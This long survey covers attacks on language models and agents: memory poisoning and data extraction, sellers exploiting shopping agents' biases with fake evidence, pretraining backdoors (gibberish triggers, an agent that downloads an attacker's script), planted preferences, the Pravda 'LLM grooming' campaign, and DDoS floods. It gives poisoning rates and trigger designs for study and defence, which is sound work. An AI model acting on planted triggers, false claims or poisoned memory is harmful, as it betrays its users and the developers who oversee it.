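*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that this attack planted its records over 95% of the time and achieved its aim 70% of the time under idealised conditions. It was much less effective when the memory already contained legitimate records, which compete with the planted one for the few places in the context window. The access checks that stop MEXTRA would also keep one user's planted record out of another user's requests. They wouldn't help if the victim's own agent had saved a stranger's text, as in the earlier example of the supplier's bank details.

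Poisoning can also be a step towards extraction. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tests current models with an attack that reaches an agent's memory through social interaction, and measures how often private data then leaks. The attack succeeded 50.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, 56.8% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 68–74% against four DeepSeek and Qwen models. Two other attacks in the same tests extracted nothing from either GPT-5.6 model, but an older method that disguises the attacker's text as trusted information succeeded 37.2% of the time against Luna and 22.4% against Terra.

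## Bias exploitation: sellers and AI shopping agents

A seller can profit from habits that a shopping agent already has, such as buying whatever is at the top of the page, without planting commands, stealing data or falsifying records. These habits matter more as people let agents shop for them, which became easier in September 2025 when OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured such habits with a mock online shop called ACES. Its product pages contained no hidden instructions, so the results reflect ordinary features such as position, price and labels.

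### The mock shop

The agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four. Its instructions are to buy a good product for a typical person, such as a mousepad, and to explain its reasons before choosing. The tests use products from Amazon listings in eight categories, ranging from toilet paper to washing machines. The researchers ran their main tests on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning modes. Newer models have since replaced all three.

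For each category, the researchers made 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some of them labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the order was random, product quality can't explain why agents bought more from some spots than others.

### The choice model

Allouah and colleagues summarise the agents' choices with a standard model from economics. Each product $i$ has a utility $u_i$, a number for how attractive the agent finds it. The chance that the agent chooses it is

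$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

The utility is a sum of terms for the product's position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The researchers used nearly 4,000 choices per model to estimate the weight of each term.

With two products, only the difference in utility matters:

$$P(1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}.$$

If two products are equal except that a better position adds 1.2 to the first one's utility, the first one's chance of being bought is $1/(1+0.30)$, or 77%. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224, so the top row would get 77% of purchases if all eight products were identical.

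*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites the 77:23 split as an ACES measurement and states that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. In ACES, the split follows from the fitted model, not from a count of purchases, and holds only for Claude. The same calculation gives 74:26 for GPT-4.1 and 59:41 for Gemini.

The fitted model estimates the average effect of each feature when products differ in many ways at once, and it poorly predicts choices between nearly identical products. Claude's price coefficient implies that it would choose a product 10% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones about one time in seven. In a direct test of this choice, Claude picked the cheaper product every time. The 77% figure therefore indicates the size of the position effect, but it doesn't predict how Claude would choose between two identical listings.

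### Position, labels and ratings

All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. The position figures in the table below come from the fitted model for eight identical products. Each position would be chosen 12.5% of the time if position didn't matter. The last three rows of the table start from a product that the agent chooses 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
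| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row's share | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Best position | Top row, second column (27%) | Top left (37%) | Top row, third column (20%) |
| Worst position | Bottom left (3%) | Bottom row, third column (4%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

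The agents were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products and much more likely to choose products the platform endorsed. But sellers can still benefit from paying for a good position, because the penalty for advertising is small. The same model predicts that Claude would choose a sponsored product in the top row over an identical unsponsored one below it about 75% of the time. For Gemini, the figure is 52%, because the penalty almost cancels the advantage of the higher position.

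Allouah and colleagues also express these effects as the price increase a seller could make without losing sales. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top row would allow an increase of 113% with Claude, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini. The larger figures are extrapolations, because most prices in the experiment stayed within about a third of the original.

Agents were less reliable at choosing the better product when its advantage was small. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars above seven otherwise identical ones, the older GPT-4o chose a lower-rated product in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 28.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Some models' explanations for their mistakes described an unusually good price or rating as a display error.

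### Rewriting a product title

Although sellers usually can't choose a product's position, they can change how it is described. To test how much this affects sales, Allouah and colleagues recorded 200 purchases in each category, then picked one product at random from those that had sold. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the shop and every competitor's sales, and asked it to write a better title without inventing anything. They then repeated the 200 purchases with the new title.

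The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, while the rest raised the product's share by 9.0 to 23.6 points.

One successful rewrite of a leather desk pad's title put the size and material first and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. This raised the pad's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but by only 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini. A seller would therefore need to know which model its customers use, or write for the most common one. Each seller in the experiment had only one attempt, and its competitors didn't optimise, so the results don't show how much a seller would gain if everyone did.

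### Putting a price on persuasion

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra an agent will pay for a product because of one persuasive sentence. They showed the agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added the sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, and each product appeared in each position equally often so that position would not favour either one.

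These are the premiums for headphones, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The #1 best seller, with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's card says one in ten return it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
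| The housing has a printed serial number | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

(Zero means that the sentence earned no premium. In some cases it put the agent off.)

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the serial number nearly every time, just as it did with strong claims about sales. Counting choices alone would therefore make the sentences look equally persuasive, but the price test shows that the serial number affected the choice only when the products were otherwise tied.

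The premiums also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Claude Sonnet usually chose the expert-recommended headphones when prices were equal, but switched when they cost slightly more. Its premium of 1.6% therefore doesn't mean that the recommendation had no effect. The figures are also rough, since premiums for a strong sales claim ranged from 10% to over 26% depending on the pair of products. The ranking of the sentences by premium changed less than the premiums themselves when the researchers reworded the task.

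Buecheler and colleagues also measured how large a price difference offsets the effect of position. When two identical products had the same price, every model nearly always chose the one listed first. But for the most price-sensitive models, a premium of at most 3.2% was enough to overcome this preference. That is far below the 113% that ACES implies for Claude's top row, probably because the two products differed only in price, while the eight products in ACES differed in many ways. Position may therefore offset a much larger price difference in a realistic shop than in a direct comparison, although the ACES figure also depends on extrapolation.

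### Well-known brands and invented evidence

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini to recommend one of ten skincare products. One came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine from brands the researchers had invented. When all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

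An invented brand rated just 0.1 stars higher than the real one won 64% of direct comparisons with it. Chu and Hou conclude that the real brand's monopoly is fragile, but this is much less true of Claude. With Claude, invented brands won only 22% of comparisons at that 0.1-star lead, and never much more than 40% however large the lead.

Invented brands could also beat the real brand by citing a clinical trial that didn't exist. They won 55% of the time with Claude, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Gemini. When the fake evidence became more aggressive, their win rate with Claude fell to 8.8%. Warnings about limited stock rarely worked on Claude or Gemini.

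The advantage mostly disappeared when every invented brand cited fake trials. When only one did, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8%, but when all nine did, it recovered to 93.8%. Chu and Hou describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand has to optimise although none gains once all of them do. They also warn that brands that opted out received no recommendations, but unknown brands had received none before anyone optimised, so opting out left them no worse off in this experiment.

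Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether such claims can make an agent reject an option that is clearly better. The agent chose from a small set of papers, products or job candidates, typically five. In the shopping task, the best product met all of the user's requirements and the others each missed one. The researchers then added a false claim to one of the worse options, or moved it to the start or end of the list. The table gives the share of choices that were correct before and after the change:

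| Change to a worse option | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper: famous laboratory (authority) | 92.5% → 60.0% | 95.0% → 57.0% | 94.0% → 84.0% | 85.0% → 68.0% |
| Product: high sales (bandwagon) | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| Candidate: recommended by a CEO (authority) | 64.5% → 44.0% | 83.5% → 41.5% | 82.0% → 73.5% | 80.0% → 74.5% |
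| Candidate: famous university or employer (brand) | 64.5% → 54.0% | 87.0% → 87.5% | 82.0% → 72.0% | 80.0% → 86.5% |
| Product: first or last in the list (position) | 86.5% → 87.5% | 92.0% → 94.0% | 86.0% → 83.0% | 89.5% → 89.5% |

The newer Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable to claims of authority than GPT-4o. Position changed accuracy by no more than 3.5 points for any model in any of the three tasks. A likely reason is that one option was always better, whereas in ACES the agent often had to choose between products with different strengths, so position could influence the choice. The results don't show that newer models have overcome position bias, because GPT-4o is older than the models in ACES and was hardly affected either.

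Tang and colleagues confirmed that the gap between options matters. When they made the best job candidate better on two of the three criteria instead of one, GPT-4o chose correctly at least 98% of the time, whatever claims they added to the others. Some smaller differences in their results may be noise, since Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on job candidates ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across comparisons even before any claims were added.

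### When the platform exploits the bias too

Affonso simulated a market in which a platform ranks the products and six sellers decide how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to pay for prominence. A formula like the ACES choice model stands in for the shopping agent. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error what earns the most money, without communicating. Affonso measures the harm to buyers as the fall in consumer surplus, defined as a product's quality minus its price.

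When only the platform learned, consumer surplus fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the platform still ranked by quality and the better sellers did more to optimise their listings. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than the 17.4% fall that the two separate effects add up to. The platform had started selling the positions that the agent favoured, so sellers of worse products could buy them and then use their product descriptions to win the sale.

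The size of the loss depends on the assumption that the agent almost ignores quality. In the simulation, the best product's quality adds only 0.1 more utility than the worst one's, while first place adds 1.3. In ACES, an extra quarter of a star in a product's rating offset the advantage of the top row for Claude Sonnet 4, and a smaller increase offset it for the other models. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the harm. The interaction between platform and sellers may still be real, since it was still 10.6 percentage points, down from 19.7, after Affonso tripled the weight on quality.

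Platforms and sellers can reach this result without knowing anything about AI. They only have to notice that selling the top positions raises the platform's revenue and that some product titles sell better than others. There is no agreement between companies, which is what competition authorities usually look for.

### Where the biases come from

Brand preference almost certainly comes from training data. In Chu and Hou's first test, the listings contained no reason to choose CeraVe, so the models must have already learned the name. The experiment can't separate the effect of how often a brand appears in the training data from the effect of what people write about it there.

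Agents may also respond to endorsements because they learned from human writing, which often includes expert recommendations and claims about popularity. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes similar tests in a realistic web shop and warns that agents may inherit and amplify human biases. Agents resemble people only loosely, though. Warnings about limited stock are common in marketing, but when prices were equal, Claude Sonnet chose the product with such a warning only 19% of the time.

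Position bias is harder to trace to human writing, because models trained on much of the same text prefer different positions. The preferred position also depends on how the program presents the products. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first item instead of the middle columns, and was about seven times as likely to choose the first item as the last. The bias therefore doesn't depend on reading a screenshot.

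Model updates can also change an agent's position bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the top row's share, as estimated by the fitted model, rose from 48% to 64%. The update mostly created a new bias, because the preview had favoured the bottom row only slightly, though Allouah and colleagues describe the change as a reversal. In a separate experiment, the released model's share for the top row rose from 59% in early August 2025 to 66% in late September, while the shares for Claude and GPT-4.1 stayed about the same. Allouah and colleagues call the agents' preferences unstable in the abstract of a later version of the study.

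Older models were even less consistent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which they chose between two texts, including product descriptions. They chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. GPT-3.5 chose it 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

This evidence counts against the idea that models absorbed one fixed position bias from human text, but it doesn't rule out training as the cause, because a new version of a model has usually had more or different training. Wei and colleagues settled a similar question about memorisation by training new models on controlled data. Nobody seems to have done this for shopping biases, so their origin remains uncertain, except for brand biases.

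The program around the model can also decide whether a bias has any effect. Chu and Hou built a version in which a search system passed only the five closest matches to the model. The real brand never made the shortlist, so its share fell from 100% to zero, even though the model's preference for it hadn't changed. (People can also plant biases on purpose, by poisoning a model's training data.)

### Security flaw or ordinary marketing

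Companies have long paid for good shelf positions and written flattering descriptions. Allouah and colleagues point out that human shoppers also favour top results and endorsed products, and that the three models were about as sensitive to price as people are. The seller of the desk pad told the truth, gave the agent no instructions and broke none of the shop's rules. A vulnerability is usually defined in part as letting someone gain something they had no right to, and it is hard to say what the seller gained that fits this description.

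Chu and Hou accept this argument and treat writing for AI agents as an extension of search engine optimisation. They call the authority claims in their experiments "standard marketing language", but those claims included clinical trials that never took place, which Chu and Hou elsewhere class as potential false advertising. Their evidence that marketing works on agents therefore comes partly from false claims.

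Tang and colleagues treat the same biases as a security problem. A user who asks an agent for the best product may get a worse one without ever seeing the page that influenced the choice. Affonso adds that a trick that works on some people will fail on others, whereas millions of users may rely on the same model. A seller can also test many titles on that model before publishing one, as Allouah and colleagues did on a small scale. Differences between models make this harder, and an update can undo the seller's work, but the seller can repeat the tests cheaply.

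Buecheler and colleagues propose truthfulness as the dividing line, which separates the desk pad from the fake clinical trials but doesn't settle every case. A product's position isn't a claim, so it can't be false. GPT-4o also paid 22% more for headphones described as kept by nine in ten buyers than for headphones described as returned by one in ten, although both statements are true and mean the same thing.

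The dispute is easier to resolve if the agent's fault and the seller's conduct are judged separately. An agent that pays 22% more because of how a fact is worded serves its user badly, whether or not the seller did anything wrong, so its developer has good reason to fix this as a defect. Calling the seller an attacker requires something more, such as deceit. Even if the bias is classified as a vulnerability, the usual defences don't work against it. An agent following CaMeL's fixed plan, for example, could still buy the wrong product.

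### Which remedies work

Allouah and colleagues tried telling the agents to ignore a product's position, and also tried adding that the user was price sensitive. The figures below are the top row's share for identical products, calculated from the fitted model, so 50% would mean no preference between the rows.

| Model | Original instructions | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position" and price sensitive |
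| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

The instruction to ignore position barely helped. The researchers call the change for Claude statistically insignificant, but their margins of error suggest a small real improvement. Stating a preference about price helped more and almost eliminated the effect of the "Overall Pick" label on Claude and GPT-4.1. A user can therefore weaken several biases at once by saying what matters to them. However, the agent may then give too little weight to quality, since ratings influenced all three models much less when the price preference was stated.

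Warnings worked better against false claims. Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to watch for possible biases and judge each option by its quality. With this warning, false sales figures lowered its accuracy in the shopping task by 8.5 points instead of 19.5. On papers, a false affiliation lowered it by 3.5 points instead of 10. The tests didn't include sellers who adapted their claims to the warning.

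Further training gave mixed results. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 50 recruitment examples that explained why the better candidate should win. When a worse candidate had a false endorsement, accuracy rose from about 68% to 76% for both models. When the false addition was irrelevant information, one model improved from 47% to 61% and the other stayed at 60%. They warn that someone could use the same method to bias a model.

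The platform could also remove the advantage of optimising for biased agents. In Affonso's simulation, sellers' tactics didn't hurt buyers on average unless the ranking depended entirely on payments. But a platform that earns money from selling positions has little reason to stop selling them. Human checking was less effective than changing the ranking, since buyers still lost 15.1% of their surplus when they overrode half of the agent's recommendations.

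Buecheler and colleagues cancel position bias in their measurements by showing each pair of products in both orders. A shopping program could similarly ask the model several times, shuffling the products each time, and buy the most frequent choice. This would cost more, and these studies did not test it as a defence. It would not address brand names or false evidence, which stay with a product wherever it appears on the page.

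## Poisoned training data: a backdoor planted with 250 documents

An attacker can deliberately plant a preference or behaviour in a model by poisoning its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. This number hardly changed as models grew, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

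### How the experiment worked

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and trained models of four sizes from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing power.

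The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the largest model, 250 of them therefore made up

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\times 10^{9}}\approx 0.0000016=0.00016\%$$

of the training data, or about one token in 620,000.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
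| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For each model size, the researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

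To measure this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If a model assigns probability $q$ to a text of $n$ tokens, the text's perplexity is $q^{-1/n}$. For example, if each token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity because random tokens are hard to predict. The researchers counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

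### Why the number stayed nearly constant

The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, producing final perplexity increases of more than 200. The amount of clean training text made little difference.

If anything, the larger models were slightly easier to poison. Anthropic's charts show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed roughly 150 to 250. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor.

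Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The backdoor probably also persists because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poison. The passages Wei and colleagues inserted, however, had less effect in a larger training set, perhaps because their models had to memorise many separate passages, whereas a model can learn the same simple rule from all 250 poisoned documents.

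Needing only 250 documents helps attackers less than it might seem. Anthropic notes that their main difficulty has always been getting any text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### Gibberish, German and harmful requests

The planted behaviour causes a loss of availability, but it reveals no data and carries out no commands. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on a website so that models become unusable when they retrieve its pages. An email containing the trigger could similarly stop a mail assistant from summarising the inbox.

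Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. In a smaller experiment, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

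They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The pattern therefore holds for at least one harmful behaviour, but the attacker must be able to alter a company's fine-tuning data, which requires much more access than publishing web pages.

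The study leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for models above 13 billion parameters, or for models trained on much more text per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a reason for caution about extending the result, because it finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on its size. However, it studies general loss of quality, not backdoors.

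Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

### A backdoor that survives an agent's training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows a more dangerous backdoor through an agent's entire training. The agent runs commands on its user's computer. When it encounters the trigger, it downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time.

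The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent using only clean data, first with example conversations, then with comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at a task.

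| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string planted in text the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The clean training did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would see no sign of a problem.

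The file-path trigger is also convenient for the attacker because an employee of the target company supplies it when asking for help with a file. To use the rare string, the attacker has to get it into something the agent reads, such as a web page.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a fake manual or change log, worked much better than fake conversations that demonstrated it. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time using documents that stated the rule, compared with 3.2% using the conversations. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

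But this attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of tasks, but with 50,000 it worked on only 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single model, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate with more documents to noise. They didn't report results for the file-path trigger with so few documents. Planting this harmful behaviour probably takes many more documents than planting gibberish, at least in models of this size.

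The success rate rose with model size, although the amount of poisoned data stayed the same. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. This remains a prediction, because their largest model was smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study.

As a defence, they recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by restricting its permissions or asking a person to approve risky commands. Designs such as CaMeL, which keep untrusted text away from the planning model, could block a trigger on a web page. These designs would help less if the trigger were in the user's own request, although a policy check might still stop the download.

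### Getting poison into the training data

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, so much of an attacker's poison would never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of success for comments posted on other people's web pages:

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013.$$

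Researchers found comments on 3.4% of web pages. When they replaced some of these comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. At these rates, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the training data. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, which seems feasible with automated posting.

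These estimates probably favour the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they didn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. They also tested only one set of data filters. Their poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document study, so 250 comments might not be enough to plant a backdoor.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions.

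### Planting a preference

A planted opinion needs no trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

When the poison made up 0.1% of the data, models with 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters both shifted towards the promoted company by about 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning for chat, the shift was 7.4 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one. The 2.6-point shift could easily be noise, because the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies.

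Larger models therefore lost more of the planted preference, whereas in the tests by Hu and colleagues they kept more of the backdoor. This may be because chat training includes many examples that could change a model's general opinions but few that contain a backdoor's trigger. The two teams also used different training data and measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The Pravda network

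A real campaign may already be trying to influence chatbots in this way. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The project called this "LLM grooming".

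The best-known evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. According to Daly, the audit asked each chatbot about 15 false claims in three styles of question, which gave 450 answers. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots debunked the claim in 48% of answers and gave no real response in 18%.

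*May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives NewsGuard's next published figure: chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting non-responses as failures. The equivalent figure for March is 52%, although the questions may not have been equally hard.

Sadeghi and Blachez say that the network floods both search results and the programs that collect web text. These are different attacks. If a chatbot finds a false article while searching the web, the article manipulates its input, even when the training data is clean. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, which suggests that search explains at least some of the answers. The audit doesn't show that the network changed any model's parameters.

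*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic reply, attributes the problem to a shortage of reliable sources. On 22 April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from two cities, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a false claim.

All 34 came from narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's own and 20 from questions the researchers matched to claims found only in Pravda stories. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they can find little else on a subject, a gap known as a data void. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

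Their own evidence is limited too, since 416 answers to 13 questions cover very few topics. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish stories that no reliable outlet has covered, and the results would look just like these.

### Why later tests disagree

Three tests from 2026 again gave very different rates. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on six chatbots. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), the largest test, collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

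| Test | Questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions based on Kremlin claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated contested or false claims |
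| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions based on propaganda and news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

The tests also counted failures differently, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the variation in their results. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to how chatbots handle questions about Ukraine in general, and the failure rate was even lower for questions that didn't come from propaganda. GDI's result shows how badly chatbots can do when reliable coverage is missing. GDI also warns that adversaries can create such gaps by inventing a story that nobody else has reported.

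*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so missing coverage doesn't explain every link to a propaganda site. Most of the citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. The answers were generally factual, so the study is evidence of which sources assistants choose, not of how often they repeat lies.

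Reliable publishers can get their work into training data the same way propagandists do. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims.

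## Resource exhaustion by request volume

An attacker can make an agent unusable by sending its model more requests than it can process, without planting anything in its inputs or training data. This is a denial-of-service attack, or a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack when the requests come from many computers. Websites have faced such attacks for decades, but a language model service can fail under far fewer requests than a website.

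### Why a model service saturates early

A web server can often return a stored page in a few milliseconds. A language model has to compute a new answer one token at a time, which can take seconds or minutes. Suppose that $\lambda$ requests arrive per second, each needs $s$ seconds of computing, and the service has $c$ workers that each handle one request at a time. The load is

$$\rho=\frac{\lambda s}{c},$$

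the share of the service's capacity that is in use. With 100 workers and 5 seconds per request, the load reaches 1 at 20 requests a second. If each request takes 250 seconds, 0.4 requests a second are enough. A website with 100 workers that needs 5 milliseconds per page can handle 20,000 requests a second.

Requests arrive unevenly, so queues form before the load reaches 1. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and randomly varying processing times), the average wait before a request starts is at most

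$$\frac{s}{c\,(1-\rho)}.$$

For the service with 5-second requests, that is half a second at 90% load, 5 seconds at 99% and 50 seconds at 99.9%.

When requests arrive faster than a service can process them, the queue keeps growing. If 25 requests arrive each second and the service can process 20, 3,000 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new request waits 150 seconds. Many programs time out before then and resend the request, which makes the queue longer. Even if none of them retry and traffic then drops to 15 requests a second, the service needs another ten minutes to clear the queue.

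In real systems, one chip usually processes many requests together, and each extra request slows the others a little. Large providers also have far more than 100 workers, but they have more ordinary traffic too, and an attacker only has to use up the spare capacity. If a service normally runs at 80% load, extra traffic equal to a quarter of the usual amount will saturate it.

### The floods on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

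OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT and its API (the interface through which other programs use its models) on 7 November 2023. These began as partial outages and became a major one the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. The Stack reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, initially suggested that demand for new products was the cause. Late on 8 November, OpenAI instead blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". Service returned to normal on 9 November, according to INCIBE's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack*.

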